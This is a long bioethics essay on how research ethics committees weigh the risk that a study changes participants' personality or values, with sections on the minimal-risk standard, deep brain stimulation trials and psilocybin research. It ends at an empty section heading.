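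Every harm of the skin test was less likely than its counterpart in daily life, so the test counts as minimal risk. A liver biopsy does not, because it kills up to 40 people per 100,000, compared with about 0.2 per 100,000 for a fairly risky car trip.

| Magnitude | Examples of harm | Daily-life comparator | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Bruise, mild nausea | Bruise | About 100,000 |
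| Small | Headache, common cold | Cold, in one day | 22,000 |
| Moderate | Simple fracture, a month of insomnia | Fracture or dislocation in a surfing contest | 70 |
| Significant | Torn knee ligament with lasting instability | The same injury at sports practice | 8 |
| Major | Psychotic episode, loss of a finger | Loss of a finger in a day of service work | 0.008 |
| Severe | Paraplegia, decades of major depression | Paraplegia from a day's skiing | 0.03 |
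| Catastrophic | Death, severe dementia | Death on a riskier car trip | 0.2 |

The method is an improvement because it makes committees show their reasons, but its results depend heavily on the choice of comparator. In the last three rows, the rate rises as the harm gets worse. Someone who applied these figures strictly would reject a study with a one-in-a-million chance of losing a finger and accept one with the same chance of death. A better set of activities would presumably remove this oddity.

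The figures for car travel also differ between sources. Shah and colleagues put a child's risk of death in a rush-hour trip across town at about 1 in 100,000. They therefore criticised the 59 per cent of chairs who thought a drug study with the same risk was much too dangerous to count as a minor increase over minimal risk. The figure in the 2010 table is a fifth as high. By that figure, the chairs were right that the drug study was more dangerous than a car trip, but they may still have overestimated the difference.

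Rid and colleagues mention personality changes once, as part of a psychotic episode, where the changes "undermine relationships" and come with terrifying distortions of reality. They rate the whole episode as a major harm, so it is unclear how they would rate a personality change without psychosis.

After treatment for depression, Martin cheerfully stopped visiting his brother in prison. How a committee scored this change would depend on whether it considered his present goals or the ones he had before the trial. The scale rates a harm's magnitude by seven factors, including unpleasant experience, the burden of treatment, loss of daily abilities, inability to pursue one's goals, duration, and how far and how easily the person can adapt. Martin has no pain, needs no treatment and has adapted perfectly, though the change seems to be permanent. He can pursue all his present goals, so by that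 measure the change is probably negligible. But he has lost two of the most important goals he had before the trial, and if the committee considers those, the change might be significant or worse.

Weak evidence would be a further difficulty. Rid and colleagues class fewer than 100 observations as weak evidence, and advise committees to err on the side of caution when they have few data. A first trial of a new intervention might have 20 participants, so its researchers would have only weak evidence about changes of character even if they looked for them.

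### How much ordinary life changes people

If a committee decides that becoming less generous is a harm and looks for ordinary activities that carry the same risk, it will find many. A devout student may lose faith at university. A man who used to live for his work may have a daughter and become willing to give up his job for her. Someone who moves to another country may lose her respect for her parents' authority, and a religious convert may stop seeing his old friends. If a study is allowed to cause any change that these experiences cause, it is allowed to change a participant's values in almost any way.

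The Common Rule exempts research on normal educational practices, such as a comparison of two curricula, as long as the research is unlikely to interfere with students' learning of required content or the assessment of their teachers. Research on a civics course that made pupils more nationalistic could therefore be exempt.

One proposed comparator explicitly concerns the formation of character. Terrence Ackerman suggested in 1980 that researchers may expose a child to as much risk as parents may appropriately impose for educational purposes in family life. Parents try to make their children honest and considerate. Binik (2017) objects in *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* that good parents disagree too much about education for this to set a limit. John Stuart Mill's father taught him Greek at three and Latin at eight. Mill blamed this training for a deep depression at twenty, but it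 also helped to make him one of the most influential philosophers of his time. If people still disagree about whether Mill's upbringing harmed him, a committee will struggle to judge research risks by comparing them with it, or with a milder version of it.

Personality measurements make the comparison more exact. Psychologists usually report changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. Someone who starts at the average and rises by half a standard deviation overtakes about a fifth of the population.

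In 2006 Brent Roberts and colleagues combined 92 samples of people tested repeatedly over the years. Conscientiousness and emotional stability rose most between the ages of 20 and 40, by very roughly a quarter of a standard deviation per decade. Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues updated this work in 2022 with hundreds of newer samples and found slightly smaller changes over a lifetime in most traits, but a larger rise in emotional stability.

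Therapy changes traits much faster. In 2017 Roberts and another team reviewed 207 studies, mostly of psychotherapy and other clinical treatments. Traits changed by an average of 0.37 standard deviations in about 24 weeks, and the change lasted after treatment ended. Emotional stability changed most. Part of this may be recovery from illness rather than a new temperament, since people score as less stable while they are depressed. But healthy people can change too. Mirjam Stieger and colleagues reported in 2021 on a three-month smartphone coaching programme in which about 1,500 people tried to change a trait of their choice. Those who were coached reported about half a standard deviation more change in the direction they wanted than people on a waiting list.

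Suppose a twelve-week course of attention training left participants half a standard deviation less sociable on average. That change would be as large as the typical change in conscientiousness over two decades of early adulthood, and it would happen nearly ninety times as fast. It would also be larger than the average change from therapy, and would take half the time.

Averages hide how far individuals move, and the minimal-risk standard is about the chance of harm to individuals. That chance can be estimated roughly. Let r be the correlation between people's scores at the start and end of a period, and q the correlation between two tests taken so close together that nobody has really changed. If the spread of scores stays the same, the standard deviation of real changes is

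√(2(q − r)),

measured in standard deviations of the trait. Values of 0.85 for q, and 0.7 for r over about seven years, are plausible for adults, and they give 0.55. If the changes are normally distributed around zero, about 3 per cent of people will lose a full standard deviation of sociability within seven years without joining any study.

Suppose the individual effects of the imaginary course are spread around the average loss with a standard deviation of 0.3. About 5 per cent of participants would then lose at least a full standard deviation. The course looks only slightly worse than seven years of ordinary life. But most of the activities that Rid and colleagues used last a day or less, and practically nobody changes that much in a day, so the course is far above minimal risk when compared with a day of ordinary life. The federal definition does not specify a period, so a committee could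 defend either answer.

These figures describe traits and may be a poor guide to values. In a 2016 study of Australian adults, Manon van Scheppingen and colleagues found little difference in trait changes between new parents and people who remained childless. Yet many new parents would say that their priorities had changed completely. A father can be as talkative and tidy as before but care about quite different things.

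### Is ordinary change a fair comparison?

The speed of a change in character seems to matter mainly because a fast change leaves less opportunity to stop or correct it. A woman who becomes colder over ten years has time to notice, and her husband has time to object. But a slow change that nobody notices may be no safer than a fast one. Nor can gradualness fully explain why ordinary change might be harmless, because some ordinary change is sudden. A religious conversion can take an evening, and a first child arrives on a particular day.

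Duration is a bigger problem for the standard than speed. One traditional argument for the standard, which Binik discusses, is that research risks replace ordinary ones. A child cannot fall off a climbing frame while giving blood in a clinic, so her total risk may not increase. Binik points out that this argument fails when a procedure's effects continue after the child goes home. A lasting change of character is the extreme case. The attention course would replace twelve weeks of evenings at home, but the loss of sociability would add to any changes that marriage, work and age later cause in the participant.

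A second reply is that people choose the experiences that change them. Adults often do choose to emigrate or have children, even if they cannot foresee all the effects, but children do not choose their schools, their religion or the country they grow up in. A volunteer who reads a frank consent form may have more choice about the attention course than a ten-year-old has about moving to Canada. The reply also makes the standard less useful, because the minimal-risk label matters most when participants cannot consent or the committee waives consent. If the changes of ordinary life are acceptable because people chose them, a committee cannot use them to justify imposing similar changes on people who have not chosen them.

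A third and more persuasive reply is that much ordinary change is open to reflection. Someone who leaves a church can usually say which arguments or events convinced her, and she can reconsider them. If a course weakens the pleasure she takes in her friends, she has nothing to reconsider, because no argument was involved. But many ordinary changes don't involve arguments either. People in their thirties do not become calmer because someone has persuaded them that calm is better. Openness to reflection therefore distinguishes, at most, some ordinary changes from others. It would give a committee reason to be less concerned about a study that used essays and debates than about one that used a drug, but the definition of minimal risk compares only the probability and magnitude of harm, whatever its cause.

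The last objection is to using common risks as a limit at all. Bullying is common and changes children's characters, but no committee should let researchers bully children to the usual extent. Binik's restriction to children who are not unduly burdened excludes this example, but it does not explain why the remaining risks are acceptable. People may accept them only because they never think about them, and psychologists have found that most of us estimate everyday dangers badly.

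Binik answers that people accept daily risks for the sake of the lives they want to lead. Parents deciding whether to drive to the shop with a child think about whether they need groceries, and would probably still go if they learned that the roads were more dangerous than they had assumed. The risk is reasonable to accept for a valuable way of life. Binik thinks that research, which is also valuable to society, may therefore impose risks of the same size.

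This is a plausible defence when the harm is a broken leg, since a trip to the shop would be better without one. But a change of values is often part of what makes an ordinary experience good. A man who had a daughter and went on caring only about his job would miss much of what makes fatherhood worthwhile. A study that reduced his interest in his career to the same extent, without giving him a daughter, would impose the change without that good. The size of the ordinary change is therefore a poor guide to what the study should be allowed to do.

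A committee that expects a study to have a lasting effect on what participants care about would do better to classify it as above minimal risk. The researchers would then have to go through full committee review and ask participants for consent. This would hinder little harmless research, because puzzles and online games rarely change anyone for long, and research on ordinary teaching is already exempt.

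## How is the risk to personality judged in deep brain stimulation trials?

Deep brain stimulation requires brain surgery, so a committee reviewing a trial has to weigh its risks, including possible personality changes, against relief from an illness that is usually severe. Researchers have disagreed for twenty years about how often these changes happen and how bad they are.

### How stimulation can affect mood and drive

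The surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain and runs wires under the skin to a battery-powered generator in the chest, which sends a steady stream of electrical pulses. Clinicians adjust the pulses by remote control and may need about six months to find good settings. An article by Stacey Kusterbeck for clinicians and ethics committees cites an estimate of 263,000 devices now implanted. *Staying "True to You" with Deep Brain Stimulation* (Hurley, 2024) describes newer "adaptive" devices, which record brain activity and change their own settings, so they might shift a patient's mood without a doctor deciding to.

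Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease usually targets the subthalamic nucleus. The parts of this nucleus involved in movement, thought and emotion lie only millimetres apart, so current meant for the movement part can spread to the others. The nucleus also seems to help people hold back while they weigh their options, which may be why some patients become hasty. Doctors usually reduce the patient's dopamine drugs after surgery, which can also change behaviour. *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, a 2025 study of Parkinson's patients, notes that these drugs are associated with both impulsivity and apathy, and that the disease itself can alter personality.

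In psychiatric trials, doctors aim to change mood or motivation. One team in Amsterdam treats obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) by stimulating the nucleus accumbens, which is involved in reward. People with OCD have intrusive thoughts or feel driven to repeat acts such as washing and checking, sometimes for most of the day.

### The man who chose mania

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a case report by the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after surgeons put electrodes into his subthalamic nucleus, he entered hospital with mania caused by the stimulation. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and had run up serious debts. His doctors considered him incapable of making his own decisions. A mood-stabilising drug did not help.

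The doctors then changed the settings. The man's mood became normal and he regained his insight and judgement, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he could not leave his bed. The doctors could find no setting between these two states. He could live in a nursing home, clear-minded but severely disabled, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself.

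After a thorough ethical review, the doctors concluded that the patient was competent to make decisions while the stimulation was off. In that state, he chose to live with mania in hospital. A regional psychiatric hospital then admitted him under a legal commitment order, as he had wished.

In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) return to the case and add that the margin between the two states had narrowed as the patient's disease progressed. His doctors could hardly have warned him of this choice before surgery. A trial that followed its participants for one year would have ended long before the problem appeared.

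The man was a patient, not a trial participant. In a trial, the team would have had to report his mania as a serious adverse event because it put him in hospital. They would probably have recorded it as "mania", a known psychiatric side effect, and the committee would have heard of the case even if none of its members were interested in personality.

### What follow-up studies have found

In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues in Paris reported on 29 people with Parkinson's disease, whom they had assessed with questionnaires and long interviews before surgery and again 18 to 24 months afterwards. The patients moved much better, had a better quality of life, and showed no significant change on cognitive tests. Yet 19 of the 29 said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. Marital conflict occurred in 17 of 24 couples, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had worked before the operation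 went back to work.

Members of the same team argued that surgery had not directly changed these patients' personalities, and thought the patients were having difficulty fitting back into family and working life. For example, a woman who has nursed her husband for ten years may not know what to do with herself when he no longer needs nursing, and he may feel just as lost.

Patients with OCD gave a more positive account. De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues (2017), in *Becoming more oneself?*, interviewed 18 of the Amsterdam patients between 6 and 91 months after surgery and asked whether they had changed as people. Thirteen felt they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged, and one felt less herself. Some who were happy overall still found particular changes alien, such as those in libido or assertiveness. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain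 Stimulation and Personality*, point out that even these patients did not think the treatment had changed their values.

These figures are a poor guide to how common each experience is, because the researchers chose a varied group and therapists sometimes recommended articulate patients. All the patients also received behavioural therapy, so the electrodes may not have caused all the changes they described. The researchers interviewed the patients only after treatment, and many had been ill since youth and could not say what they would have been like without OCD.

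A man the researchers call Adrian had had OCD for 45 to 50 years. The stimulation changed him within minutes, and he estimates it removed about 95 per cent of his compulsions. He became open and spontaneous, started going to parties with his wife, and switched from listening to the Rolling Stones to Johnny Cash. He believes he is now the man he would have been if he had never fallen ill. His wife is glad that he suffers less, but he often behaves inappropriately in company, and she feels that "this is not the man I married". He would count as a great success in his trial, and nothing in his own account would lead an investigator to record an adverse event.

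Relatives may notice changes that patients miss. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, a 2015 study by Pham and colleagues, gave personality questionnaires to 40 patients before surgery and three months after it. The patients' answers showed a drop in persistence and in "self-transcendence", a trait that includes spirituality and a sense of being part of something larger. Relatives reported that the patients were acting with less forethought, a change that de Haan and colleagues say the patients did not report themselves. The study compared about 17 scales and sets of ratings, so chance alone would produce roughly one result below the usual threshold of p = 0.05. The drop in persistence (p = 0.006) is fairly convincing, but the evidence for changes in self-transcendence and forethought is weaker.

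The most useful figures for a committee are in *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (Merner, Frazier and colleagues, 2024). The researchers invited every suitable Parkinson's patient approved for surgery at the Cleveland Clinic over nearly two years, which avoids the bias of picking interesting cases. Before the operation, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, such as humour, kindness or determination. The patient and a partner, usually a spouse, rated how strongly the patient showed each one before surgery and 6 and 12 months after it.

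On average, the ratings rose. Merner and colleagues counted a change as meaningful if it was at least one standard deviation by the sixth month. Of the 49 patients with complete results, 23 reported a meaningful gain in at least one characteristic and 4 reported a meaningful loss. Their partners' ratings were similar, with gains in 21 patients and losses in 4.

Four in 49 is about 8 per cent, but with so few patients the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent. A study of this size could also miss a rarer harm. If stimulation badly changed one patient in fifty, there would be about a 37 per cent chance that none of the 49 was affected. The study also had no control group, and a patient who feared losing his sense of humour might not have thought to list his caution with money.

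In one study, 19 of 29 patients felt strange to themselves, while in the other only 4 of 49 lost something they valued. Doctors may have become better at choosing patients and settings between the two studies, but the researchers also asked about different things. A man may be as kind and funny as ever, by his own account and his wife's, and still say that he does not feel like himself.

### Have the claims outrun the evidence?

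In 2018 Frédéric Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued that ethicists had created a "bubble" of speculation about personality change after DBS. They searched more than 1,500 articles and found very few first-hand studies of the question. According to Pugh and colleagues' summary, Gilbert's team judged that only 12.5 per cent of first-hand studies gave significant evidence of a link between DBS and personality change. None of the eight studies that had investigated the link had a control group, and many of the ethicists' examples came from reports on single patients. Such reports are a poor guide to how often personality changes, because doctors are far more likely to write up a patient who goes bankrupt than one who returns to ordinary life.

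Gilbert and his co-authors also suggested that the changes may occur because patients struggle to adjust to being well, or because relief from one set of symptoms exposes an existing psychiatric problem. They worried that careless claims that patients lose their identities could deter people from a treatment that would help them. Merner and colleagues share this worry and add that such claims may stigmatise people who already have implants.

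Pugh and colleagues agree that ethicists had paid too little attention to how rare these changes are. But they doubt that the controlled trials Gilbert's team wanted could show whether the changes result directly from stimulation or from the patient's recovery.

Suppose a woman with a severe tremor becomes tactless after surgery. The cause could be the stimulation itself or her relief from the tremor. If she is tactless at settings that don't reduce her tremor, and tactful when the device is off, the stimulation itself is probably responsible. If some settings stop the tremor but leave her tactful, relief from the tremor is not enough to make her tactless. But if she loses both her tremor and her tact whenever the device is on, and both return whenever it is off, either explanation fits. Pugh and colleagues think personality changes often occur this way.

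To separate the explanations, researchers would need a comparison group who had recovered just as much without stimulation. DBS is usually a last resort, so few such people exist. Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, came closer than most by comparing 17 patients with DBS to 15 who received their Parkinson's drug through a pump. The patients and their relatives judged afterwards how the patients' personalities had changed. Because the groups were small and the ratings relied on memory, the comparison could reveal only a fairly large difference.

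Expectation is another possible cause of reported personality changes. De Haan and colleagues describe a trial in severe depression in which 3 of 15 patients responded to real stimulation and 2 of 14 responded to sham stimulation, with the electrodes in place but switched off. Patients who expect brain surgery to change their personality might likewise report a change that the current didn't cause.

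Pugh and colleagues also defend the weaker kinds of evidence. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's scale for ranking evidence includes case series and reasoning from mechanisms, though near the bottom. A committee may use them if nothing better exists, as long as it keeps their weakness in mind.

Their example of reasoning from mechanisms is anorexia nervosa, for which researchers have proposed several stimulation targets. If doctors stimulated a circuit that helps a patient resist compulsions she already wants to resist, there would be little reason to fear for her authenticity. Stimulating a region that regulates emotion might change how she feels about things in general. Stimulating the nucleus accumbens might make food rewarding in a way that has nothing to do with what she wants for herself. A committee could use this reasoning to ask different questions about each trial,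 even before any patient had had the operation.

The man who chose mania shows how a single case and knowledge of mechanisms can support each other. His mania and his ability to move came and went together, so comparing him with the stimulator on and off could not show whether stimulation caused the mania directly or he was reacting to being mobile again. A direct effect is much more likely, because mania is a known effect of stimulating this part of the brain and people who regain the use of their legs do not usually develop megalomania.

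Gilbert and his co-authors have the better argument about Parkinson's disease, because surgeons have operated on so many people that ethicists can reasonably be expected to quote rates. Their standard is less helpful to a committee reviewing the first trial in a new illness, since only that trial could provide the controlled evidence. Both sides agree that findings from one illness and one target do not straightforwardly apply to another.

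### What committees are told to check

*Deep Brain Stimulation in Anorexia Nervosa* (Park, Singh and colleagues, 2017) gives the most detailed advice, the Oxford Neuroethics Gold Standard Framework, which is written for ethics committees and researchers. The framework grew out of a pilot trial, approved by an Oxford ethics committee, in people with severe and long-lasting anorexia. *Mentally ill bring new issues to brain research* (2009) gives advice to IRBs from the psychiatrist Peter Rabins, who helped organise a 2007 consensus conference on DBS for disorders of mood and behaviour. Kusterbeck's more recent article includes a short list from Lauren Sankary, a clinical ethicist in Dallas.

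| | Oxford framework | Rabins | Sankary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Full capacity, judged by someone independent of the trial team | Participants consent for themselves after an assessment | Plans in case a patient later loses capacity |
| Consent | Allow for the desperation of patients and families | Explain that DBS may rule out some scans and devices | Adequate safeguards and realistic expectations |
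| Relatives | Ask how they will support the participant and what they will be told | No need for a relative to co-sign | A chance to think through the long term with the patient |
| Removal | No separate question | State when the team would remove the device, and who pays | Weigh the surgical risks and plan for removal |
| After the trial | Continued surgical support and a handover of psychiatric care | Settle who is responsible for batteries and electrodes | Access to the device and follow-up care |
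| Personality | In the checklist, only identity and values as they affect capacity | Not named | "Cognition, behavior, and mood" |

The Oxford framework covers identity and values thoroughly before the operation. People with anorexia often feel that the illness is part of who they are, and some value thinness above life. The assessor therefore asks who the patient thinks she would be without anorexia, how the illness's values affect her decision, and whether she feels able to choose recovery. Park and colleagues recommend a standard interview to test the patient's capacity to consent to research, followed by a longer conversation about her hopes and motives. In their own trial, the independent assessor was an ethicist from another university who was also a psychiatrist specialising in eating disorders.

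The checklist has no question about whether the treatment might change a patient's personality or values. Elsewhere, in a paragraph on long-term harms, Park and colleagues list personality changes alongside neurological effects and mood changes. They also drew on principles in which the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, urges caution about uncertain effects on personality. A committee that worked only from the checklist could easily approve a trial without discussing such changes.

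Park and colleagues are right that some changes of personality may be a goal of treatment. A woman who recovers from anorexia should care less about being thin, and recording this as a harm would be absurd. But she may also miss the illness as a way of coping, and her relationships may suffer as she stops being a patient. The researchers may be tempted to describe whatever happens as recovery. If they listed before the trial which changes they hoped for and which would worry them, the committee could check the results against that list.

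Rabins's advice is more practical. He asks who will replace the batteries once the study has ended, and whether the researchers should also provide rehabilitation. He wants studies to assess the risk of suicide because there had been reports of suicidality after DBS, though nobody knew whether the procedure had caused it. The article does not list personality change as a risk, even though it says researchers became interested in DBS for mental illness after seeing changes in mood and behaviour in Parkinson's patients.

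Sankary's list likewise puts such effects under cognition, behaviour and mood. This would cover mania, gambling or apathy, but not clearly a case like Adrian's. In the same article, another ethicist, John Banja, mentions devices that interfere with a person's identity and personality, but he is discussing adaptive DBS in general, not giving committees something to check. By contrast, *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, a review from December 2025, gives personality and identity their own heading. It concludes that changes are not the norm and are usually mild, temporary and manageable. For Parkinson's disease, Merner's figures broadly support the claim that changes are not the norm. There is much less evidence from psychiatric patients, and the Dutch doctors could not manage their patient's mania without leaving him bedridden.

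Relatives have a small part in this advice. The Oxford framework treats them mainly as supporters, who should know the warning signs of infection, depression or mania. Leentjens and colleagues want researchers to make sure that a partner or family has not pressured the participant into joining. Both precautions are sensible, but neither requires the team to ask a relative whether the participant has changed, although the Parkinson's studies suggest that relatives can notice a loss of forethought that patients miss.

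*Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease*, a review of interview studies, describes Australian research from 2020 in which patients and caregivers, interviewed before surgery and nine months after it, seemed to have only limited awareness of personality change as a risk. A committee can address this fairly easily by asking for a plain sentence about this risk in the consent form and a conversation that includes the partner, if the patient agrees.

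All this advice is about what committees should do. The survey of US committee chairs on neurological trials does not show what they do about personality in practice. In the Oxford trial, at least, a committee approved a protocol with a built-in study of the ethical problems. Park and colleagues knew of no other psychiatric DBS trial that had one.

### Does switching off the device undo the change?

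Doctors can turn DBS down or off, but they cannot restore brain tissue that surgery has destroyed. Pugh and colleagues call DBS "relatively reversible" and consider it much less likely than destructive surgery to leave a patient worse off overall. A committee can more easily accept an uncertain risk if the team can stop when something goes wrong.

Some changes clearly reverse. The Dutch patient's mania subsided when his doctors altered the stimulation settings. Adrian's taste in music also seems to have depended on the stimulation. A 2014 case study by Mariska Mantione and colleagues reported that when his stimulators' batteries ran down, he lost interest in Johnny Cash and returned to his old favourites.

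But switching off the stimulation usually brings the illness back as well. The Dutch patient lived with a reversible personality change on a psychiatric ward because the alternative was being unable to move. Pieter Ooms and colleagues reported in 2014 that mood and anxiety can also worsen sharply when doctors suddenly switch off stimulation for OCD. A consent form can accurately state that "the device can be turned off at any time", but it should also describe what patients would be going back to.

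DBS also continues until someone chooses to stop it. Pugh and colleagues contrast this with pills, which wear off, so the patient decides every day whether to take the next one and sometimes notices what life is like without it. DBS patients normally decide whether to stop while they are being stimulated, so they may be judging the change with an outlook that the stimulation produced. Leentjens and colleagues add that patients can stop taking a drug or ignore a therapist by themselves, but depend largely on their doctors for the stimulation settings.

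Switching off the device does not undo what a patient did while it was on. The Dutch patient still owed money after his judgement had returned, and a marriage that ended during two years of impulsive behaviour would not resume when the stimulation stopped. The brain also does not return exactly to its state before surgery. Inserting the electrodes damages a little tissue, removing them requires another operation, and a person who has lived differently for years will have formed new habits and memories that do not depend on the stimulation.

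This also affects how researchers should test for personality change. Sankary suggests a crossover trial, in which each participant has a period of real stimulation and a period of sham stimulation without knowing which is which. A relative who also didn't know could rate the participant's behaviour in both periods. But such a trial works only if the effects of the first period fade before the second begins. A tremor usually returns within minutes of switching off the stimulation, but other symptoms can take weeks to return. If a loss of patience or generosity lasted longer than the gap between periods, the participant would score much the same in both, and the researchers might conclude that stimulation had not changed her.

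## How is the risk to personality and values judged in psychedelic trials?

Psilocybin, the active drug in "magic mushrooms", wears off within a day. If a participant leaves a trial with a different temperament or a new view of God, doctors can't try to reverse the change by turning down the treatment, as they could with a brain stimulator. A committee therefore has to judge the risk of lasting change before anyone takes the drug.

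Psychedelics such as psilocybin and LSD act on a serotonin receptor in the brain and strongly alter perception, emotion and the sense of self for several hours. Researchers are testing them as treatments for depression, post-traumatic stress disorder, addiction and the anxiety of dying patients. In a typical trial, the participant meets the staff to prepare, spends the day in a comfortable room with two monitors while the drug acts, and discusses the experience afterwards. According to Baylor College of Medicine's *Reviewing Psychedelic Research* (2026), a guide for ethics committees, most of these drugs have low toxicity at the usual doses. The main dangers are psychological, such as acute anxiety during the session and, rarely, a prolonged disturbance. The guide mentions mystical experiences that may lead to "transformative life changes", but does not class these changes as a risk or a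 benefit.

According to ArentFox Schiff's *Altered States, Standard Rules*, a presidential order of April 2026 meant to speed up psychedelic research left psilocybin in Schedule I, the US legal category for drugs with high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Baker Donelson's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Psychedelic Drugs for Clinical Investigations* (2026) reports that the company Compass Pathways planned to apply for approval of a psilocybin treatment in the last quarter of 2026.

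### What trials have found

The idea that psilocybin changes personality comes largely from a 2011 paper by Katherine MacLean, Matthew Johnson and Roland Griffiths of Johns Hopkins University. They pooled two double-blind trials in which about fifty healthy volunteers took a high dose. Afterwards, the volunteers scored higher on openness in a standard questionnaire about five broad traits. Openness includes curiosity, imagination and feeling for art. Among those who had a full mystical experience, which includes a sense of unity with everything, openness was still higher more than a year later. Personality in healthy adults usually changes slowly, so a lasting shift after a single day was surprising.

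The researchers could control who took the drug and when, but not who had a mystical experience. *Predicting the Intensity of Psychedelic-Induced Mystical and Challenging Experience* reports that the volunteers' openness beforehand was hardly related to how mystical their experience was (r = 0.12). This counts against the explanation that open people have mystical experiences. But something else, such as high hopes for the session, might have produced both the experience and the change in scores. Many of the volunteers also regularly took part in religious or spiritual activities, so a secular patient with severe depression might respond differently.

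Later studies have given mixed results. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* points out that the rise in openness was not significant in the original trial. A later study of healthy volunteers, which had no placebo, found higher openness six months after psilocybin. A placebo-controlled trial by the same group found no significant change in openness after one month, only a rise in conscientiousness.

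Another team gave two doses of psilocybin to patients whose depression had not responded to other treatments. Three months later, openness and extraversion had risen and neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and low mood, had fallen, but the trial had no control group. *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* reports that patients' ratings of unity, bliss and spiritual experience were not associated with the change in openness, so the trial did not reproduce the link MacLean's team had found between mystical experience and openness. With only about 20 patients, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate link. Patients who reported more insight during the session tended to become less neurotic (r = −0.47) and more extraverted (r = 0.54).

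A randomised trial with 59 depressed patients is more useful to a committee because it compared psilocybin with escitalopram, a common antidepressant. Patients in both groups also received psychological support. *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression*, a 2026 review, gives these estimates of how their personalities changed over six weeks:

| Trait | Psilocybin | Escitalopram |
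|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | −0.63 | −0.38 |
| Disagreeableness | −0.47 | −0.26 |
| Impulsivity | −0.40 | −0.35 |
| Conscientiousness | +0.30 | +0.22 |
| Openness | +0.23 | +0.28 |

Openness rose about as much with escitalopram as with psilocybin, so psychedelic experiences may not have caused the rise. Recovery from depression could explain it, because depressed people often lose interest in music, books and new places, and regain it as they recover. The trial had no untreated group, so it cannot show how much either drug contributed.

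Neuroticism fell more with psilocybin, but the trial was too small to measure such differences well. With about 30 patients in each group, a difference must be roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation for a simple comparison to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

*Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues, 2021) used the same trial to study beliefs about reality and consciousness. Patients rated their agreement with claims, for example that another realm exists beyond the physical world, or that mind is a fundamental quality of everything. After six weeks, the psilocybin group had moved 0.45 standard deviations away from a purely physical view of the world, while the escitalopram group had not changed significantly.

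The direct comparison between the groups gave p = 0.041 on a one-tailed test, which counts only a shift in the predicted direction. The more usual two-tailed test would give about 0.08, above the conventional threshold of 0.05. The trial therefore provides only suggestive evidence that psilocybin can alter such beliefs. Patients can also usually tell whether they have had a full dose of a psychedelic, and knowing this may change how they answer questions about other realms.

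### What surveys of users have found

Surveys reach many more people than trials, but those people chose to take a psychedelic and to answer questions about it. Timmermann and colleagues also surveyed 866 people who planned to attend a psychedelic ceremony, but compared only 122 of them over time. These 122 had moved away from physicalism by 0.33 standard deviations after four weeks and 0.46 after six months. Among the 53 who had never taken a psychedelic before, the shift at six months was 0.73. The survey had no comparison group, and the people still responding after six months may be those for whom the ceremony mattered most.

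Part of the change may come from other people rather than the drug. Psychedelics make people more suggestible for several hours. In Timmermann's statistical model, beliefs shifted more in people who had felt emotionally in step with their group, and the strength of this link depended on how inclined people were to conform. Belief in fate was also higher after four weeks, but most of that increase had faded by six months. Timmermann and colleagues suggest that the other new beliefs may have lasted because psychedelic culture reinforces them. If so, the monitors' beliefs could matter in a clinical trial too, and a committee could ask what the monitors will say to a participant who thinks she has met God.

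Nayak and colleagues at Johns Hopkins (2022) surveyed 2,374 people, on average about eight years after a psychedelic experience. The share who called themselves believers in God, a higher power or an ultimate reality rose from 29 to 59 per cent, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Explore the Concept of Belief Changes*.

But the survey included only people who reported a psychedelic experience that changed their beliefs, so it can't be used to estimate the risk of conversion. They also had to remember what they had believed years before. *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness* (Nayak and Griffiths, 2022) has the same problems. It reports that the share of 1,606 respondents attributing consciousness to insects rose from 33 to 57 per cent.

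Nayak, White and colleagues (2024) questioned people both before and after their experience and found much less change. In *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, they report that participants attributed minds to more things afterwards but were no more likely to call themselves believers. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*, a commentary on the debate, describes the study as finding "little to no change in metaphysical beliefs". The study is better evidence than the rise from 29 to 59 per cent because the researchers did not select people whose beliefs had changed. It also conflicts with the ceremony survey. Taking the drug in a ceremony may influence beliefs more than taking it elsewhere, but nobody has tested this explanation properly.

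Surveys of personality have similar limits. *Examining changes in personality following shamanic ceremonial use of ayahuasca* followed 256 people who drank ayahuasca, a psychedelic brew from South America, and surveyed people who knew them. Neuroticism changed most, falling in both the drinkers' and their acquaintances' reports. Reports from acquaintances make the finding more credible, but many of these people presumably knew about the ceremony and may have expected a change.

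Few studies ask about values directly. In 2024 Logan Neitzke-Spruill and colleagues published interviews with 26 people who had attended psychedelic retreats. All but one described some change in their identity, values, beliefs, desires or behaviour, most often in behaviour. This is good evidence that people can feel changed in these ways, but not of how common such changes are. People with a dramatic story may be more willing to give an interview, and nobody had assessed the 26 in the same way before they went.

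A change in beliefs about reality can also change a person's values, though the two are distinct. Someone who comes to think insects are conscious has a new reason not to kill them, and someone who decides death is not the end may worry less about her health. A committee can reasonably treat lasting change as a real possibility whose frequency is unknown. It has no good reason to assume that the change would be large, or that an ordinary antidepressant would not also change a patient's personality.

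### What committees ask about

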